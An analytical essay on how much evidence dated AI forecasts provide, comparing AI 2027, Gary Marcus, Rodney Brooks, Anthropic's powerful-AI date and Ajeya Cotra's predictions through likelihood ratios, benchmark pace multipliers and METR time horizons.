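Some correct predictions carry no information because they were already true when they were made. In AI 2027, OpenBrain writes down the rules its model should follow and trains the model to follow them. In grading this passage, Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that companies were already doing this when the scenario came out, and wrote that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Anyone who followed the field, including Narayanan and Kapoor, would have given it a probability close to 100%.

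Predictions a few months ahead can be nearly as easy. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from October, found that the scenario's forecasts for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and concluded that it would be unwarranted to dismiss such scenarios. One commenter objected that forecasts made in April 2025 for mid-2025 had not seemed radical at the time, and thought that even a hardcore sceptic would have been unlikely to make a much larger error.

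A reader who accepted the label of sceptic replied that their technical expectations differed much from those of AI 2027 only from the start of 2027, when a fictional model called Agent-2 makes human researchers almost unnecessary. The reader considered that step a jump and mostly did not expect it to happen. Even if every prediction AI 2027 made for 2025 had come true, that would therefore have been almost no evidence against this sceptic's view.

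The post's author replied that nobody had alternative forecasts to compare with AI 2027's, but the AI Digest survey offers a partial comparison. AI 2027 predicted 65% on OSWorld by August 2025, while the survey's median respondent expected 60% by December. On SWE-bench, AI 2027 predicted 85% by the middle of the year, while the survey's forecast was 88% by the end of the year. AI 2027 thus predicted progress some months earlier than the survey's respondents, who were themselves optimistic.

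Even that gap is a weak test, because AI 2027 was written later, with several more months of results available, and the pattern of errors differs between the two benchmarks. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench. On OSWorld, the survey's forecast was too low, while AI 2027's was roughly right but a little early. The exact pace of progress matters for AI 2027's own dates, but a delay of a few weeks on a benchmark is little evidence about whether AI will later take over AI research.

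### When both sides are wrong

The survey's largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the ranges did.

An outdated starting figure explains some of this. The survey gave revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's number from August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have produced a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was far too low.

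Forecasters with excellent records made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, later reviewed the answers in Planned Obsolescence and found them somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The respondents underestimated revenue even though they were probably more optimistic about AI's near future than almost anyone else in the world.

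Epoch AI suggests that AI was becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines had predicted. Revenue grew faster than expected, but respondents with short timelines were half the sample, and nothing in the survey suggests that they had expected anything like $30 billion. The credit belongs to those who forecast fivefold growth, whatever they thought about superintelligence. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

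The common-ground essay's forecast about science may turn out to be a larger shared error. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the Millennium problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages by the time another model had put the proof into a computer-checkable form. OpenAI released 706 further results in October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November.

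Hardly anyone had expected AI to solve a Millennium problem, or help to solve one, so soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that even after the first problem was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

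Whether these results contradict the essay depends on how one reads "independently" and "science". People at OpenAI chose the Navier-Stokes problem after hearing rumours of a rival effort, and the proof relied heavily on a strategy that the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. An OpenAI researcher compares the team's role to a bumblebee carrying information between groups in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Claude also worked with a mathematician on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so its methods may not carry over to biology or chemistry.

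The forecast could therefore still prove correct on a strict reading, and its deadline is more than two years away. But human scientists also build on each other's work and take suggestions from colleagues, and they still get credit for their discoveries. By that standard, the forecast already looks wrong for mathematics, though it remains open for sciences that depend on experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how such an error should change a reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader gives 40% probability to the AI 2027 view, 40% to the Princeton view and 20% to a third view, that progress is faster than either side expects.

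| View | Credence before | Chance it gave to an early AI discovery | Credence if the discovery happens | Credence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 40% | 12% | 26% | 43% |
| Normal technology | 40% | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Faster than either | 20% | 50% | 53% | 12% |

If the discovery happens, the odds between the two original views move only from 1:1 to 1.2:1, about a quarter of a bit. But both views lose much of the reader's trust, and the third view goes from least likely to most likely. A reader who compares only the original two will find them still nearly even and miss this more important change.

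Real forecasters hold something like the third view. The common-ground essay notes that major AI companies claimed they would automate AI research and achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, which it considers too fast. The mathematical results should raise a reader's trust in those claims somewhat, but how much depends on whether the skill extends beyond mathematics. Williams thinks the proof might foreshadow faster AI progress, but also that models might solve the hardest maths problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

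The example assumes that the two sides gave the discovery similar chances. That assumption matters much more when a shared prediction fails than when it comes true. Two people who both consider an event likely might give it 95% and 85%, a ratio of only 1.12 if it happens. Two people who both consider it unlikely might give it 12% and 2%, a ratio of 6 if it happens. The essay gave no such figures. Strong AGI could by definition discover new science, so anyone who gave it a fair chance of arriving by early 2029 must have given independent discovery at least the same chance. AI 2027 probably gave discovery a higher chance than Narayanan and Kapoor did, so the mathematical results should move a reader somewhat towards AI 2027's view of capabilities.

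The same problem is more serious for the forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 side agreed with it "only barely". When the essay appeared, their medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect strong AGI any time soon. The two sides could agree on this forecast even if the AI 2027 side gave strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029 and the normal-technology side gave it 2%. With those probabilities, if 2029 began without strong AGI, the likelihood ratio would be 0.98/0.65, or about 1.5, in favour of the normal-technology view. If strong AGI arrived before then, the ratio would be 17.5 in favour of AI 2027.

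By November 2026 the agreement was in doubt, because Lifland and colleagues had returned to expecting fully automated AI research in 2027. That forecast is hard to reconcile with expecting early 2029 to look much like 2025.

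## Forecasts that something will not happen by a given date

People who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close often forecast that it won't arrive by a given date. A typical forecast is that nobody will have it by the end of 2026. With a few weeks to go, this forecast looks very likely to come true. But most people who expect AGI soon didn't expect it by then either, so that outcome would also fit their view.

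Suppose one side gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the date and the other gives it 1%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.10 in favour of the second side, about what Christiano would have gained if no AI had won Olympiad gold. A reader who started at even odds should then favour the second side by 52% to 48%. If AGI does arrive, the ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the first side, and the same reader should favour the first side by 91% to 9%.

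A sceptic can repeat the forecast every January. If one side puts the chance of arrival at 10% a year and the other at 1%, they give five years of non-arrival a probability of 0.90^5 = 59.0% and 0.99^5 = 95.1% respectively. The ratio is 1.61, the same as multiplying five yearly ratios of 1.10. A reader who adjusted a little each year has therefore already accounted for the sceptic's five-year record. Counting both the yearly results and the five-year record would use the same evidence twice and give a ratio of 2.6. Ten sceptics making the same forecast would not strengthen the evidence either, because they were all right about one event.

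If the event does not happen by the given date, the odds in the sceptic's favour rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability the rival gave the event. Only a sceptic who was certain that it would not happen reaches this limit. The limit is 1.11 if the rival gave the event a 10% chance, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%.

Few people with short timelines give the same probability to every year. In the invented forecast from the first section, which had its mode in 2027 and its median in 2030, the probability of arrival before 2027 was only 4%. The table compares both that forecast and a steady 10% a year with a sceptic's 1% a year.

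| No arrival by the end of | Ratio for the sceptic against 10% a year | Ratio for the sceptic against the forecast with its mode in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| 2027 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 2028 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 2029 | 1.46 | 1.85 |
| 2030 | 1.61 | 2.11 |

A correct forecast of "no AGI by 2026" provides almost no evidence against the second forecast, and another year without AGI would provide much more. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a forecast for a date by which the two sides disagree about whether AGI will exist. If correct, it could raise the odds in its favor by a factor of nearly 2 relative to the half of AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030. The post also argues that no benchmark score, even 100%, would show that a system is AGI, so the two sides would first have to agree on another test.

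### Who was on the other side

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, wrote one of the best-known sceptical lists, *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. His high-confidence predictions included no AGI in 2025, continuing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), AI agents that would be "endlessly hyped" but unreliable, and AI replacing less than 10% of the workforce. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct.

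Most of those sixteen forecasts do not distinguish Marcus's views from those of the AI 2027 team, who also expected agents to be unreliable in 2025. The team would surely have given "no AGI in 2025" a probability of well over 90%, and their scenario has no mass unemployment that year either.

Marcus did name an opponent, though. In April 2024 Elon Musk had guessed that AI smarter than any single human would "probably" exist around the end of 2025. If "probably" meant 60% and Marcus gave it 1%, then its failure to appear favours Marcus by a ratio of 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5. That is meaningful evidence for trusting Marcus over Musk, but it doesn't compare Marcus with any other forecaster.

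Sceptics also made better forecasts about AI agents than company leaders did. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls the chief executive of Salesforce promising a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. He contrasts this with what customers got, citing ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. People who had trusted the executives over the sceptics should have changed their minds.

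People who predict that something will not happen by a given date can find many confident forecasters who disagree. *2025 in AI predictions* (Jessica Taylor, 2025) collects dozens of forecasts, including one by David Patterson that there was "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of 2026. A forecaster who gives non-arrival no chance gets the worst possible score if AGI doesn't arrive by then. But Taylor warns that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI, so being more accurate than them is a low bar.

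Marcus predicted no AGI "in 2026 (or 7)" and doubted that many people would publicly disagree. He was right that few would disagree about 2026. Even the AI 2027 team expected AGI later, as a remark by Kokotajlo in Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) confirms. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, gave a 5% chance that an AI would beat the top human expert in every field by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, the result will favour a sceptic who gave it 1% over Cotra by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

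The "(or 7)", which extends Marcus's forecast to 2027, is riskier, especially now that Lifland and colleagues expect fully automated AI research that year. Marcus also took a risk in predicting that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, because anyone expecting the boom to continue would have disagreed. However, he added that valuations might rise before they fell, so a rising market in 2026 can't count against him.

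### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast is a much better test for sceptics than Musk's, because the company builds some of the strongest models and stated its expectation in an official document. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%. He still thought AI that powerful was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

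In the essay that introduced the term, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on computer tasks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt turned this into three things such an AI could do: carry out AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work of any one company or lab in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. He expected that AI would obviously be unable to do any of these at the start of July 2027, in which case he will consider the forecast clearly falsified.

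Anthropic never gave a probability, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. Compared with Greenblatt's 6%, that gives a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.50, or 1.9, in his favour if powerful AI doesn't arrive by the date, and 0.50/0.06, or 8.3, in Anthropic's favour if it does. But Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post about the document, while in the document itself it wrote only that powerful AI "could emerge" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic meant 25%, non-arrival would favour Greenblatt by only 0.94/0.75, or 1.25. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that the date was an outdated company position that nobody had officially withdrawn, in which case even 25% may be too high.

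Greenblatt warned against making too much of the result on its own, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions fail half the time. He would have preferred to check predictions for earlier dates as well, but Anthropic had published almost none. One exception was Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt and Taylor judged that it had not come true in time, although Greenblatt considers the share of code a poor measure of how useful AI is.

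He wrote the checkpoints himself by shortening AI 2027's timeline to about 60% of its length and working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering task that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No limit given |

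Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row, so the two forecasts should have come apart by the summer.

Progress was faster than he had expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his credence in fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He was most wrong about software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about four times as long as on the standard tasks used by METR, which evaluates AI models, but it was around twenty times as long.

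Whether AI company staff were speeding up on Anthropic's schedule depends on which estimate one uses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites Greenblatt's estimate that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive, Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for coding, and an average of 4x in an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Greenblatt's figure is almost what he had predicted for engineers at the end of the year, while the survey's figure is above the June checkpoint. The estimates don't measure quite the same thing, so each side has some room to argue that the result supports it.

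As of early December 2026, powerful AI has not arrived. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI kept improving with scale for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. By September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. But he still wrote as though powerful AI was ahead, discussing how to use the time before models reach critical levels of capability.

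Greenblatt will therefore probably win, though nobody can confirm this before July 2027. He could also win on the date while being wrong about the larger question of how far off powerful AI is. If it arrived in the autumn of 2027, Anthropic's forecast would have missed by months, and its overall view would look much more accurate than that of someone who had expected a wait of up to ten years.

If AI companies deliberately slow down, powerful AI may not appear by mid-2027 even if they could have built it. Its absence would then be weaker evidence against Anthropic's view of what was possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called in November for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

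### A rule that works until it fails

A long run of correct forecasts that something will not happen can mislead, even if each year's result is given little weight. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. Until one happens, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly 0%.

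Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a pandemic at 2% every year, which is exactly right, and another puts it at 0.1%. They are scored by the probability they gave to what happened. After thirty years without a pandemic, the second is ahead by a factor of (0.999/0.98)^30, or about 1.8. There is a 55% chance of thirty such years in a row, so more often than not the worse forecaster will have led throughout. If a pandemic then strikes in year 31, the first forecaster gains a factor of 20 and finishes ahead by a factor of 11.

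Something similar happened with the Millennium problems in mathematics. In a forecast that Taylor collected, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem in 2025. None did. The expert panel's forecast worked out at about 6% a year, so the panel gained a factor of 0.94/0.40, or 2.35, on McLau. Then OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026. McLau had made no forecast for that year, but someone who thought the same way and gave 60% again would have gained a factor of 0.60/0.06, or 10, on the panel. Over the two years, that person would be ahead of the experts by a factor of about 4.3, even though a reader comparing their records at the end of 2025 would have trusted the experts more.

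Cotra's forecasts for 2026 give a fuller test because they came with probabilities. In each of five areas, Cotra named one task that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year (80%) and a harder one that it probably wouldn't (20%). Cotra scored these forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Expected (80%) | By August | Not expected (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
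| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at the card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
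| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

The last entry is debatable. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could check, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. Cotra, who had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, counted it anyway. One failure in five matches what a forecaster should expect from predictions made at 80%, though this one failed with more than four months of the year left.

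A firmer sceptic might have given each of the five harder tasks a 5% chance, compared with Cotra's 20%. If the five are independent and the other four are still undone on 31 December, the sceptic would gain a factor of (0.95/0.80)^4, or about 2, over Cotra on those four, but lose a factor of 0.20/0.05, or 4, on the mathematics paper. The sceptic would therefore end up behind by a factor of 2 despite being right about four of the five tasks. An enthusiast who gave every task 50% would do worse, trailing Cotra by a factor of 2.6.

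Some people Cotra respects had said in January that the forecasts were probably a little too bullish, so they would have underestimated progress too. Cotra thinks AI reached the milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected, but did not automatically raise the forecasts for more extreme events, such as the 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

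### Forecasts that follow from a theory

A dated forecast can be more informative if it follows from a theory about why the event won't happen. Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a response to AI 2027, lists about twenty expectations for the end of 2027. Lunt, a programmer, distinguishes shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind finds new and useful connections. Lunt argues that language models are good only at shallow thinking, partly because they keep little besides their written words from one step to the next, and that progress should therefore level off. Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will not have automated AI research, will not be meaningfully improving itself and will not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident".

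Lunt gave no probabilities and overestimated the other side's confidence. Lunt describes the AI 2027 team's forecasts as centred on about 2027, which would imply a 50% chance that AI research is fully automated by the end of that year. Alexander's own description implied about a one-in-five chance of events moving as fast as the story. If AI research is still not fully automated at the end of 2027, a sceptic who gave that outcome a 1% chance should gain credibility relative to the team by a factor of about 1.24 (0.99/0.80), rather than about 2 (0.99/0.50).

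Predicting that a single plot event will not happen counts for even less, since the team considered many of them unlikely. But Lunt also made the bolder prediction that none of the dramatic ones would happen: no theft of a model by Chinese spies, no serious presidential talk of nationalising AI, no return to an older model for safety reasons. If the AI 2027 team gave six such events a 15% chance each, and they were independent, the chance of avoiding them all would be only 38%. A sceptic who put that chance at 95% would gain a factor of 2.5 if none happened. In reality most of the events depend on very fast progress, so they would tend to happen together or not at all, and the gain would be smaller.

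Lunt's deadline is still a year away, but evidence already counts against the theory. The proofs of 2026 were not accidents, even though human mathematicians contributed important ideas to them. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's improvement of AI is now the main reason for faster progress. The two sides differed most on these points. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up research by 2026, so it must have implied a good chance of meaningful self-improvement by the end of 2027. If that chance was 60% and Lunt's estimate was 10%, self-improvement by that date would shift the odds against Lunt by a factor of 6, enough to cancel several correct predictions about jokes, novels and humanoid robots.

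The roboticist Rodney Brooks has a theory with a better record. He argues that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and that people confuse them. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had done pretty well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic.

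Many of Brooks's predictions are that something won't happen before a given year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared seven more of them settled early. He had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks can't see it going from ten to 50 in 2027. He counted Waymo's cars even though they still get help from remote staff, which isn't what he meant by driverless. He had also said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%.

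People disputed Brooks's forecasts when he made them. He remembers people taking great offence at his electric car forecast in 2018, and the head of SpaceX was promising people on Mars far sooner than Brooks expected. Readers who believed those promises should now trust Brooks more about how long it takes to deploy machines in the physical world. His record lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI diffuses slowly. It is much weaker evidence about AI 2027, which doesn't depend on robots or driverless taxis spreading before AI companies automate their own research.

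A "no earlier than" forecast can also be wrong in only one way, which is if the event happens sooner. Brooks wrote that no robot would give elderly people general physical help before 2028, and he will be equally right if one arrives in 2029 or 2060. He took more risk when he also gave a latest date. He expected space companies to be flying tourists on short trips above the atmosphere more than once a week by 2026, but they aren't. He also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a hit, but admits he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the date.

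## What a scenario's early accuracy says about its later stages

Each forecast on Brooks's list can be right or wrong by itself, but AI 2027 is a single story in which each stage leads to the next. By December 2026, the dates for almost everything before its takeoff have passed. The accuracy of these early stages can't by itself establish that the ending has become more believable, though readers may feel that it has, and they may be right. Philosophers of science call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

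Suppose a theory predicts rain tomorrow, and it rains. The theory becomes more probable, and so does a longer theory that adds "and the Moon is made of cheese", because it also predicted rain. But the rain is not evidence about the Moon. It only rules out one way the longer theory could have been false.

### Confirming half of a story

A reader might give a scenario's opening a 50% chance. They might give its ending a 30% chance if the opening happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't, since the ending could also come about another way. The full scenario then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, and the ending has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 20%.

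When the opening comes true, the probability of the whole story doubles from 15% to 30%, but the probability of the ending rises only from 20% to 30%. The chance that the ending follows if the opening happens stays at 30%.

The doubling would have happened whatever the ending was, because it depends only on the 50% the reader gave the opening. The table compares three readers who all start with 20% credence in the ending.

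| Chance of the ending if the opening happens, and if it doesn't | Whole story, before and after | Ending, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 15% → 30% | 20% → 30% |
| 20% and 20% | 10% → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| 10% and 30% | 5% → 10% | 20% → 10% |

The reader in the bottom row should believe the story twice as much as before and its ending half as much. For example, someone might think that fast, alarming progress would frighten governments into stopping the AI companies, while slower progress would let a disaster develop unnoticed. For that person, an accurate opening to AI 2027 makes its race ending less likely.

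The 30% is the reader's credence in the ending given an accurate opening, so it should already include any extra trust the authors deserve for getting the opening right. Raising it again after the opening comes true would count the same success twice.

The crucial step in AI 2027 is the move from automated coding to superintelligence. A reader who doubted that step in April 2025 needs direct evidence about it, such as how much AI speeds up AI research.

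### The authors' grades for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 chapters of AI 2027. They expressed each numerical result as a pace multiplier, which is real progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. A multiplier of 1x means progress was on schedule, and 0.5x means it was half as fast as predicted.

AI 2027's worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Models gained 2.5 of the expected 13 percentage points, which by simple division is about 0.2 times the predicted pace. Comparing only the final scores, 74.5% and 85%, makes the miss look much smaller because models had already reached 72% when the forecast began.

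The scenario's financial predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October 2025, a level the fictional OpenBrain had reached in June. Computing power mostly grew on schedule, except perhaps for the largest single training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no leading company had done a training run substantially bigger than the one behind GPT-4.5, from February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies reveal so little about this.

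Lifland and Kokotajlo's combined figures ranged from 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, hence the headline figure of roughly 65%. A plain average of the individual predictions gives a more flattering 75%, and the median is 84%. But seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and those had held up well. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight would need to average only about 53% to produce a mean of 75%. They averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted once. This made sense because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power, and the capability predictions measure that more directly.

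AI R&D uplift, the speed-up in AI research from using AI tools, was far behind the scenario's forecast, but this grade is hard to interpret. When the scenario came out, METR had not yet published its experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. In a comment, the AI Futures Project said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, and that the grade was arguably too harsh.

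In a hypothetical case, a forecaster estimates that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 and predicts a factor of 1.4 a year later. The true factor turns out to have been 1.0 at the start and 1.2 a year later. The speedup grew by as much as predicted, but it only reached the level where the forecaster thought it had started. Progress could therefore be graded as 1x the predicted pace, based on the increase, or as zero, based on the level reached. The first grade is more relevant to judging whether the forecaster understands the trend, but the second is more relevant to dating a takeoff, because AI still has to cover the whole distance from the forecaster's assumed starting point.

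One of the scenario's few qualitative misses affects its later stages. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead among the top American companies to be zero to two months, rather than the three to nine months OpenBrain has in the scenario. The slowdown ending depends on using a lead to work on safety, so this miss should make readers less confident in that ending, even if the race to automate research is on schedule.

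### One set of time horizons, two grades

The time horizon is the measure closest to the scenario's main argument, and it was graded against two curves. METR's figures for coding tasks were rising at 1.04x the pace of the first, a central trajectory among the runs of the team's April 2025 model that produced superhuman coders in March 2027. They were rising at only 0.66x the pace of the second, the curve on the graph the team originally shared, because that graph contained an error. Progress was therefore about on schedule by the corrected curve and about a third too slow by the original one. The corrected curve is the better guide to what the model implied, but readers in 2025 had seen the original.

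Both grades use the 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes four times out of five. METR's headline figures usually give the 50% horizon, which is much longer. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) pointed out that METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter there compared the 25 minutes with a graph on which AI 2027's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against the model. Someone who mistakenly used the 50% figure would have thought the model was on track.

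The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons varies from model to model. GPT-5's 50% horizon was between five and six times its 80% horizon. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a ratio of about 14. An AI that can sometimes do very long tasks may still be unreliable on fairly short ones, and a company needs reliability if it wants to stop checking the work.

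The time horizon estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's data are therefore more reliable for measuring how fast horizons grow than for judging whether a model has reached a particular horizon.

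Even the growth rate needs to be interpreted with care, because some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A smooth run of early doublings may partly reflect a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

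### Faster grades in 2026

In August 2026, a month after the update to about 75%, the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. But it had also changed which predictions it graded. It dropped those about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the poor SWE-bench result, and those about computing power in late 2025, which had mostly been accurate. It also began to grade public and internal uplift separately. Some of the change from 65% may therefore come from the new selection of predictions rather than from faster AI progress.

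The biggest numerical error was about public attention. AI 2027 predicted that people would become more concerned about AI, but the survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no progress. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a forecaster who can replace the measure after seeing the result is taking less risk than the original prediction suggested.

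The authors considered the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In the second, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and nearly half of the country's AI computing power ends up with one collective. The authors thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. They got the technical gap about right, since it was around six months in the story and seven by a measure that combines many benchmarks. In the story, OpenBrain had secured itself against organised cybercrime by then, but the authors judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents.

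These results affect later events in the scenario differently. Weak security makes the theft of a model in 2027 more plausible, but the absence of a Chinese national project makes it less plausible that the thief could use the model to join a race between two governments. That race is the main reason OpenBrain refuses to slow down in the race ending. Averaging the results into one multiplier hides this difference, because a scenario could score 90% overall and still be wrong about the event that one of its endings depends on.

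### The scenario's figures for the end of 2026

Some of the predictions for 2026 are nearly due. In the story, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. When set to match the story's pace, the team's timelines model implied an 80% time horizon of about three work weeks by the end of the year.

| Measure | Expected by the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
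|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $81 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | Above $1.4 trillion |
| Time horizon on coding tasks | About three work weeks, at 80% success | Up to 27 hours, at 50% success |

Anthropic's revenue is far ahead of the scenario. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes the $81 billion figure from the company's filing with the US financial regulator. Annualised figures can exaggerate because they multiply a recent good period, but the company's actual sales support this one. Third-quarter sales were $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Four such quarters would total $68 billion, which is still more than the scenario projected.

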